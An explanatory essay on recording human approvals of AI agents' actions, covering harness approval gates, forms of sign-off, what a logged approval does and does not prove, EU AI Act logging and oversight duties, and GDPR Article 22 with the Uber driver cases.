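# Recording human sign-offs on the actions of AI agents

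## What it means to sign off an agent's action

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. A tool is anything the program can operate, such as a database search, an email account or a company's payment system. Agents now pay invoices, change software and write to customers, and many organizations want a person to approve the steps that could do serious damage. A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person, the approver, to allow or refuse an action that an agent has proposed.

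In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 could stop and ask a person before acting. Countersigning is far older than AI, but agents change who keeps the record. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent often records its own approvals, so the evidence that a person was in charge of the agent may come from the agent itself.

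### An invented payment

The following case is invented. A manufacturer uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare the transfers. On a Tuesday, the agent proposes to pay €48,000 to a machine-parts supplier that the company has used for years. The invoice matches an order and the amount is right. But the supplier's bank details in the company's files changed on Monday, after an email that appeared to come from the supplier's finance office.

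Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send emails like this one, and money sent to the wrong account is hard to get back. The invoice can't confirm whether the change is real, but a call to a phone number the company already had on file probably could. Under company rules, a finance manager must approve or reject a payment of this size.

### From proposal to log entry

A language model produces text, so it cannot move money by itself. Some of that text is tool calls, each of which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, the values the tool needs. Here the tool makes bank transfers, and the arguments are the supplier, amount, account number and invoice number. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool calls and can pause them for approval. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the agent's working loop, tools, context handling and guardrails as parts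 of the harness.

The harness starts by checking its rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, these rules can deny an action, ask a person about it or allow it. The harness tries them in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Anthropic's documentation says that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions to the model affect what it attempts, but not what the harness permits. "Always check with finance before paying" is therefore only a request when typed into the agent's instructions, but writing it as an ask rule creates an approval gate, the point at which the harness holds an action until a decision on it arrives. Some organizations put the check in a separate service. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes one that answers every call with "allow", "deny" or "require approval".

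OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes what happens when the rules require a person to approve a tool call. Instead of executing the call, the kit records that an approval is pending, pauses the run at the end of the turn and returns all the pending approvals. Developers can save the paused run in a database and shut the program down, so the finance manager could answer on Thursday without the program running in the meantime.

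In the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system stores a snapshot of the call and its arguments, sends a request to the designated approver, and lets the agent do other work in the meantime. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the snapshot, so the arguments don't change between the request and the approval.

A gate needs a rule for what happens if the person doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a reminder, a safe default or an orderly stop. Approvers can at least say yes or no, and some toolkits also let them edit the arguments first. The action that runs then differs slightly from the one the agent proposed, so a decent record needs both versions.

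Claude Code lets people attach a comment to most one-time answers. If the answer is "no", the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal. If the answer is "yes", the harness runs the action before passing the comment on. In a payment tool that worked this way, answering "yes, provided someone has phoned the supplier" would release the money even if no one had phoned yet.

If the answer is yes, the harness runs the tool, the transfer goes to the bank and the software writes log entries. Anthropic's reference for Cowork, its desktop agent, gives a fair idea of what these entries contain. For each permission decision, Cowork records the user's account and email address, the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a code for where the decision came from. It records the tool's arguments in a separate entry when the tool finishes, along with whether the tool succeeded and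 how long it ran.

An approval in the log does not prove that the action took place, so the decision is worth distinguishing from the outcome. Shaw points out that when a system logs each decision before delivering it, the decision may reach the agent too late or never, but the entry stays in the log.

### Who is involved

The user is whoever gives the agent its task. With a programming agent, the user is normally also the approver. For payments, Zhao cites the common control under which one person approves a payment and another makes it. When an agent makes the payment, the approver has to be someone other than the person who instructs or configures the agent, otherwise one employee controls both the payment and its approval.

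The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines two more terms, "provider" and "deployer". The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, reproduces the definitions on its website. A provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the manufacturer bought its payment agent from a software company that sells it under its own brand, the software company is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. A manufacturer that built the agent and put it into service under its own name would be both.

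A complete record depends on both the agent's developer and its deployer. In a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make developers responsible for building pause mechanisms and logs. Deployers choose which kind of oversight to use and configure the logging to suit. A developer may leave out a field that an investigator later needs, and a deployer may never turn on the export. Cowork, for example, sends its events to an organization's own log store only after an administrator enters the address, and if network rules block that address, the events are lost without warning.

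### Forms of approval

The simplest form of sign-off is approval of a single action, where a person gives one answer about one tool call. It is also the most common form in the systems that Wang and colleagues examined, where the request often contains little more than the raw command. For the €48,000 payment, the finance manager would get a request about this transfer and no other. That request has room to mention Monday's change of bank details, though whether it does depends on the screen design.

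In a batch, the approver sees several proposed actions together. Accounts departments have worked like this for decades, with one signature approving a payment run of forty transfers. Anyone who scrolls through the batch can still see the arguments of every payment.

A person approves a plan earlier, before the agent has worked out the details. Devin, a programming agent, has a person review its plan and later the finished code. A finance manager might approve "pay all invoices due this week that match a purchase order". The €48,000 invoice matches one, so the plan covers it, but the manager has never seen the account number because nobody had filled it in when they approved the plan.

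With a standing permission, one answer covers future actions too. Claude Code offers "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of the same pattern, and saves the rule for later sessions in the same project. OpenAI's kit has a setting that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. Because the setting applies to the whole tool, a manager who used it on a harmless €90 payment in the morning would also have approved the €48,000 payment, unless another rule prevented it. The log may then contain an "accept" for the larger payment that traces back to a real person who was considering only the smaller one.

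In review after the fact, the agent acts first and a person checks later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a middle tier of this kind, between actions that need no approval and actions that must wait for it. In this tier, the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and leaves room to undo. The guide makes sending money wait for approval but puts sending an email in the middle tier, which is lenient because most emails can't be unsent. A later review is not strictly a sign-off, because the reviewer no longer has a proposal to refuse. It can still catch errors and lead to better rules, but a record should label it as a later review.

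### A click, an authority and an examination

If a payment went to a fraudster's account and the log shows an "accept" under the finance manager's account at 14:02 on Tuesday, people will want to infer three different facts from that entry: that the manager pressed the button, had the authority to approve the payment, and examined it.

A recorded approval does not prove that a person pressed the button, because software can also approve actions. Cowork's log records whether a decision came from a user, a configuration setting or a hook, which is a small program that runs automatically at set points. OpenAI's kit lets developers have code approve certain calls, and Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier, an automatic filter, reviews actions in the user's place. An action approved in any of these automatic ways has not been signed off. Even when the log attributes a decision to a user,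 it identifies only an account, and someone else may have used it, since colleagues share accounts and leave screens unlocked.

Clicking to confirm an agent's action does not establish that the action was authorized, because authority depends on the organization. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the step in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy also requires a grant, a permission from a separate authorization server, that covers the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such grant, so the email violates the policy despite the confirmation.

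Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, lists the conditions for delegated authority to be valid: someone granted it, nobody had revoked it, it covered this action, and it was in force at the moment of use. The entry at 14:02 would look the same if the finance manager could approve payments only up to €25,000, or had been standing in for a colleague only until the previous Friday. Janssen similarly points out that a log of what ran does not show whether anyone had enough time to step in and stop the action.

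The hardest of these facts to establish is whether the manager examined the payment. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent by agents, notes that a timestamped acceptance proves that a party agreed but doesn't show whether the party understood. Financial auditors have long known that signatures have the same limit. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), guidance from the regulator of auditors of US public companies, warns that checking for a signature "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". According to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), auditors look instead at the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate anomalies, the reviewer's conclusions, and the reviewer's competence and authority.

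Rubber-stamping is approving an action without examining it. It can result from laziness, but also from approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many requests, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The manager may have read "invoice matches purchase order" on the screen and assumed that everything had been checked, when only the invoice had been.

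Zhao holds that no record can show what an approver understood. That seems right, but examining something can leave traces that a record can capture. For example, a log may show that the manager opened the history of the supplier's file, or there may be a note of a phone call with a name and a time. Such traces can be faked or go missing, and a diligent person may leave few of them, but they are far better evidence than the approval click.

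### Why organizations keep the record

Some organizations are legally required to record human sign-offs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, and other laws require proof that a person took part in a decision. Determining whether any of these laws apply to a given agent takes some work.

Audit is another reason, and it covers more than a company's accounts. Companies tell customers and insurers things like "a person approves every large payment". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. Most such claims specify none of these. A company that waits for an audit to work them out cannot go back and record sign-offs from earlier months.

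Records also help explain failures. After the €48,000 has gone, the manufacturer needs to know whether the agent changed the bank details because of the email, whether an employee did, and whether the approval screen showed the new account number, because each answer calls for a different fix. Bengio and colleagues stress that an agent's record has to let people reconstruct the whole chain of decisions and actions, since the step that caused the failure may have come well before the one a person approved.

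If an approved action causes a loss, someone will have to answer for it. Singapore's IMDA, the government authority that issued a governance framework for agents, observes that accountability can become diffuse when many parties are involved in an agent's life cycle, and it advises organizations to define who is responsible for what. A sign-off attaches a person's name to the action, which can be unfair to that person. A manager who approved a payment after seeing only "Supplier, €48,000, matches order" has a reasonable defence if the record includes what was on the screen. If the log kept only the name and the time, the manager loses that defence but is still recorded as the approver.

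These purposes call for different extracts from the same record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an action record link the original request to the permissions, the policy, the tool call, the data it touched and any checks or escalations. It also proposes a separate view for each kind of reader. Users need the consequential steps and the current state, developers need the errors and the detailed sequence, and auditors need the policy and software versions and any overrides. People affected by the action should see only the part that concerns them, with the reason claimed for it, the provider responsible and the remedy available to them. In the invented case, they include the supplier, which is still waiting for €48,000 for the machine parts it delivered.

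## Finding out what the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For the many agents outside that class, the Act does not require human approvals or a log of them. An organization therefore needs to determine first whether its agent is high-risk. The European Commission publishes the Act article by article on its AI Act Service Desk website, which has the official wording of most of the duties relevant to sign-offs.

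### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk through product law if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product. Annex III matters more for office agents. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so a use that isn't on it is not high-risk under Annex III, even if a mistake would be expensive.

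Suppose the manufacturer with the €48,000 invoice also uses an agent to read job applications, rank the candidates and send rejections. This agent is high-risk because Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people. The payment agent is not, because no entry covers paying a company for machine parts. The nearest entry concerns the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, and the Commission's draft gives a tool used to assess companies from their balance sheets as an example of a system that is not high-risk. The Act places stricter requirements on the recruitment agent because it addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while losses between companies are mostly a matter for other laws.

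Having a person approve an agent's actions does not take the agent out of the class. Under the draft, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A provider can claim an exemption for a system with a minor role, such as doing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a later human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating them automatically from their personal data. A provider would have a decent claim for an agent that only converts CVs into a single file format, but none for the agent that ranks candidates, even if a recruiter signs off every rejection.

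Splitting the work between several agents doesn't help either. If one agent extracts facts from the CVs, another scores them and a third writes the letters, the Commission would assess them together as one system. Its draft mentions agentic systems by name on this point.

Many agents have no fixed purpose, and their providers offer them for any kind of office work. According to the Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the agent drawing up shortlists. Deployers can also change a system's risk class. If the manufacturer used its payment agent on job applications, it would be modifying the agent's intended purpose and could take on the duties of a provider under Article 25 of the Act.

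The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postpones the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment postpones Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 without changing their wording, so a company can already design its systems to comply with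 them.

Systems already on the market are also exempt until their design changes significantly, provided that the first unit of that type and model was lawfully sold before the relevant date. The manufacturer could in principle buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without any of these duties. But providers of agents often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

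### Automatic logs under Article 12

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes.

One purpose of the logs is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it. A sudden rise in the recruitment agent's rejections of older applicants would be such a situation. The logs also have to support post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing check on how its system performs once customers are using it. Finally, they have to let the deployer monitor the system's operation, as Article 26 requires.

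None of these paragraphs mentions approvals, but there is a good case for logging them anyway. When a recruiter refuses to approve a rejection letter the agent drafted, that refusal is probably the clearest sign anyone will get that the ranking went wrong, and a deployer that doesn't record refusals will struggle to monitor the system. However, this argument depends on what "relevant" means, and a provider could answer that the agent's own inputs and outputs are enough.

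A provider satisfies the first paragraph by building a system that can log events automatically. The paragraph does not list the fields a log must contain.

### What overseers must be able to do under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that sends rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that only drafts them. Providers can build measures into the system, such as an approval gate in the harness, or specify measures for the deployer to take, such as a rule that a senior recruiter looks at every rejection of an internal candidate.

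Article 14 then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
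- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

This list doesn't include approval before each action, so a provider could try to meet Article 14 with a monitoring screen, a stop button and a way to undo decisions. How well that works depends on whether the action can be undone. A recruiter can reverse an agent's ranking two days later but can't unsend a rejection letter, and a candidate who has read it may already have taken another job. For actions like this, the ability to override the agent's output is of little use unless a person can do so before the agent acts, which is a strong reason to require approval first.

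The Act requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that they resisted it, so the wording is weaker than it may look. A warning above the approve button might arguably satisfy it. Whether awareness changes what people approve is an empirical question, and the answer matters for choosing approvers and setting their working conditions.

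### The one system whose log must name people

Article 12 does list minimum fields, but only for the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. These are remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. For example, a camera network might search a station crowd for faces on a watchlist. Point 1(a), as reproduced by the civil liberties group Statewatch, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport would be excluded.

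For remote identification, the logging capabilities must at least provide for recording:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- "the identification of the natural persons involved in the verification of the results"

The last item, paragraph 3(d), refers to the verification required by Article 14(5). The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. So if the system matches a passer-by with the watchlist, two people have to check the match before a guard stops anyone, and the system has to be able to log who they were.

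The two-person rule in Article 14(5) does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so this exception could cover a large share of cases. The logging rules in Article 12(3) have no such exception. If national law lets a single officer confirm a match, the log must still include the times, the database and the matching input. It is less clear whether the log must also name the officer, because Article 12(3)(d) covers the people "referred to in Article 14(5)", and in this case there may be none.

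When police use an AI system to search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 also requires them to document each use in the police file. It forbids them from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

Even where the two-person rule applies in full, the required log names both people but doesn't show whether they checked separately. If the second person confirmed a match four seconds after the first, with the first person's answer on the screen, the log would still contain both names, even though the second check would add very little.

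### What this leaves open for every other system

The recruitment agent and the camera network are both high-risk systems. Yet neither Article 12 nor Article 14 expressly requires the recruitment agent's log to name the recruiter who approved a rejection, or to record what the recruiter saw, how long they took and what reason they gave.

Lawyers could read this gap in two ways. On a narrow reading, legislators expressly required names in the log for one kind of system, so the requirement doesn't extend to others. On a broader reading, Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and when a person's decision contributes to a system's effects, tracing those effects requires knowing who decided. The narrow reading fits the text better, and a provider that relied on it would probably not be breaking Article 12.

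Its customers, however, would struggle to show that they comply with Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an inspector asks whether the person who approved a certain rejection in March was one of them, the manufacturer can produce a training certificate for each recruiter, but it can't connect any certificate to the decision if the log only contains "accept". Deployers therefore have a strong practical reason to record the approver's identity, even though the Act doesn't order them to. A name in a log is also personal data, so data protection law governs how long the company can keep it and who can see it.

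An express duty to obtain approvals may come instead from the provider's instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow. If the instructions for the recruitment agent state that a person must approve each rejection, the manufacturer is legally bound to have someone do so, even though no article of the Act mentions rejections. Deployers can still organize their own staff and resources, including which recruiter approves what, but they can't drop the step because the queue has become too long. Anyone looking for the exact duties on a bought agent should read its instructions as closely as the Act.

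### Keeping logs for six months or more

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as those logs are under their control. Article 19, whose text the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, sets this duty for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law.

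Six months is the minimum, and companies that treat it as the default are likely to regret it. A candidate may complain about a rejection long after receiving it, so the "appropriate" period for a hiring system should allow for that.

The condition about control matters for agents because their logs are often scattered. If the software company hosts the recruitment agent and the manufacturer never turned on the export, the manufacturer may control no logs and so have none it must keep. The provider must still keep any logs it holds, but the manufacturer has to ask for them.

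Some companies have people approve an agent's proposals outside the system, by email or in a ticketing tool. The agent's log may then show only that the agent went ahead, while the decision is in a mailbox that the company empties after 90 days. Those emails are arguably not logs "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", so the six-month rule may not cover them. An organization that wants to prove its sign-offs has to set the same retention period itself for the agent's log and for the mailbox or ticketing tool.

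Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. The manufacturer must therefore tell its applicants that an AI system is involved, but the article does not require it to tell them who approved the rejection.

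### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several grave harms, including a person's death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. If the recruitment agent had systematically rejected women over fifty, that could count as a serious incident because of the breach of rights.

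Under Article 73, the provider has to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The outer limits are:

- 15 days in the ordinary case
- 10 days if a person has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

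A first report may be incomplete. Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they can't reach the provider, the deployers take on the reporting duty.

The time limits run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. Sign-off records may be evidence of when that happened. If a recruiter refused to sign off a letter on 2 May with the comment "third woman over fifty this week, no reason given", the manufacturer will struggle to argue that it first noticed the pattern in July. This risk doesn't justify recording fewer comments, but someone should be reading them.

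Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In an agent, the cause may be in the model, its instructions or the approval screen. An engineer who rewrites the screen to see whether approvers then spot the problem could destroy the only evidence of what the original screen showed them. Saving a copy of the old version first would limit the damage, but the provider would still have to inform the authorities before making the change.

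Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a provider sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, instead of the national authority when the same company or group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. This would normally apply to a recruitment agent that a large AI laboratory builds on its own model. A software company that uses another company's model for the same kind of agent would still report to the national authority.

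Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. The amendment did not postpone it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the article that determines which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027 it is hard to name a provider that the duty clearly binds. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft, with a reporting template, until 26 September 2025.

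### Fines

Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, puts the maximum fine for a deployer that breaches Article 26 at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties and must take the interests of smaller companies into account. For small mid-caps (firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise), the 2026 amendment limits the fine to the lower of the two figures.

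Where the AI Office is the supervisor, it can impose fines for a breach of any applicable provision of the Act. It can also demand periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company, for example, refuses an inspection or gives incomplete answers during one. These powers expire five years after the infringement. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could therefore be investigated up to four and a half years later, without the records that might clear it. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but the company may already have deleted its logs by then.

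### Standards and guidelines still to come

Companies usually learn what a broad EU requirement means in practice from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission has requested standards on logging and human oversight.

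The harmonised standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had just become a final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment, so neither was finished. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one fits it to the Act and contains the annex that links its clauses to the legal requirements.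 A company that adopts only ISO/IEC 24970 may therefore have good logs but no presumption that they satisfy Article 12.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, dates from May. According to its public scope statement in the iTeh Standards catalogue, it provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging in any sector. It is mainly for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, chiefly providers. The statement does not specify whether a log must identify approvers, which Article 12 leaves open for most systems.

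A draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development. In March 2026, ISS, Serbia's standards institute, approved a project to adopt it. The scope in the Serbian entry has almost the same wording as the logging draft's, with "transparency and human oversight" in place of logging. It doesn't indicate whether the standard will cover approval gates or the time an approver needs.

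The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the articles on logging, oversight and deployers. Its May draft on classification mentions guidelines on the high-risk requirements only as future work. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14. It may help a company organize its oversight, but it can't create a presumption of conformity.

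Outsiders have trouble following the work on the standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. A provider that wants to sell a recruitment agent in December 2027 has to design its logs well before then, and for now it has to base them on the wording of Article 12.

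## Other laws that ask for proof of a human decision

Article 12 of the AI Act leaves most providers free to decide whether a log names the approver. Some other laws are stricter. Data protection law can forbid a company from making a decision about someone unless a person really took part in it. Drug makers and stockbrokers have for decades had to follow rules on what to record about a signature or review. Those rules were written for paper forms and early databases, but they still apply when an agent prepares the document.

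### The GDPR's test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The article covers the agent that rejects job applicants, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. It mostly doesn't cover the manufacturer's payment agent, because the manufacturer's suppliers are companies.

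Other jurisdictions have copied the idea. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 of which expressly give people a right to human intervention.

Under the official guidelines, which the EU's data protection authorities last revised in February 2018, an employer can't escape Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every rejection, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), summarizes the guidelines as requiring human intervention that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, companies should also record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement a process has and at what stage. This record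 describes the process in general, so it isn't a duty to log each approval.

The stage matters because an approval can come too late. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automatic score was an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided. Suppose the recruitment agent ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and signs off on rejecting the other 380 as a batch. A court could well find that the ranking was the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) relies on SCHUFA to argue that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment concerned two separate organizations, so its effect inside a single company is less certain. Still, an employer would be unwise to offer its AI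 Act paperwork as proof under the GDPR that a person made the decision.

People also disagree about whether Article 22 focuses on the right kind of human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people who must act before a decision takes effect from people who supervise a running system and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything fits the first description but oversees nothing, and a good supervisor may protect applicants as a group better. But a supervisor who never looked at a particular rejection can hardly have taken part in it, so a company that relies only on supervision would still need one of Article 22's exceptions to cover its rejections.

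### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The main question in a dispute between Uber and four of its drivers was what a company must show when it claims that people reviewed a machine's output. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, only the message to driver 3 described what the driver had allegedly done.

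Uber said that its software only made the first selection, using dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's information that could confirm or rule out fraud. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that Uber described the two employees' decision as unanimous, and that the judge concluded Uber didn't deactivate accounts without human intervention.

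On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It did not find that the risk team was a fiction. Its objection was that Uber had not shown the team's work to be, in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several pieces of evidence were missing:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions.
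- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had, a gap that the court mentioned expressly in a passage quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
- There were no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team, after a warning and a temporary block, had spoken to a driver and only then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

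Driver 3 lost on this point. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with the driver before closing the account, and the driver didn't dispute it. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. It therefore gave more weight to an undisputed interview than to a written protocol with two reviewers and a unanimity rule.

Despite the ruling, the employees in Kraków may have examined every file with care. Uber maintained afterwards that its process included meaningful human review and pointed out that the rulings concerned only a few drivers from 2018 to 2020. But the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and it is hard to show that a review was careful if there is no record of it.

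#### What Uber could have filed

A better record would have started with a case file for each driver. Uber needed to record the fraud signal as the reviewers received it, the other facts they looked up, and each reviewer's own conclusion, with a reason that referred to that driver's trips. It also needed to record any contact with the driver, including the driver's answer, or the reason for not making contact.

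The missing evidence included a training record for the reviewers and a written statement that they could keep an account open against the software's advice. Together, these would have addressed the court's remark about qualifications.

Uber could also have used statistics to show that the human step changed outcomes, for example (with invented figures) that the team received 1,000 signals in a quarter and cleared 140 drivers. If the team had cleared nobody, the software might have been excellent, but Uber would have needed the case files to prove that anyone was checking. These records are inexpensive to keep at the time, but most are impossible to reconstruct five years later.

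#### What followed

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the factors behind the automated decisions and their relative weight. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, says that Uber had supplied only more information about its human review. The court had already ruled on that review and refused to reopen the question.

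In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far. Uber has appealed.

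In the 2023 case, Uber claimed that a human had reviewed its decisions but failed to prove it. The fine is a separate case, about temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these blocks. Even a temporary block counted as a significant decision, because a blocked driver earns nothing from Uber. If an agent pauses an account until someone looks at it, that pause may already be a significant decision.

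In a related ruling on the same day, the Court of Appeal held that Uber's automatic pricing, taken as a whole, affected drivers considerably because it applied to every ride. A company that sends only large individual decisions to a person for review could therefore miss the combined effect of many small ones.

### The UK's version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful" has moved from the guidance into the law. The Act also requires anyone applying the test to consider how much the decision relies on profiling, and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

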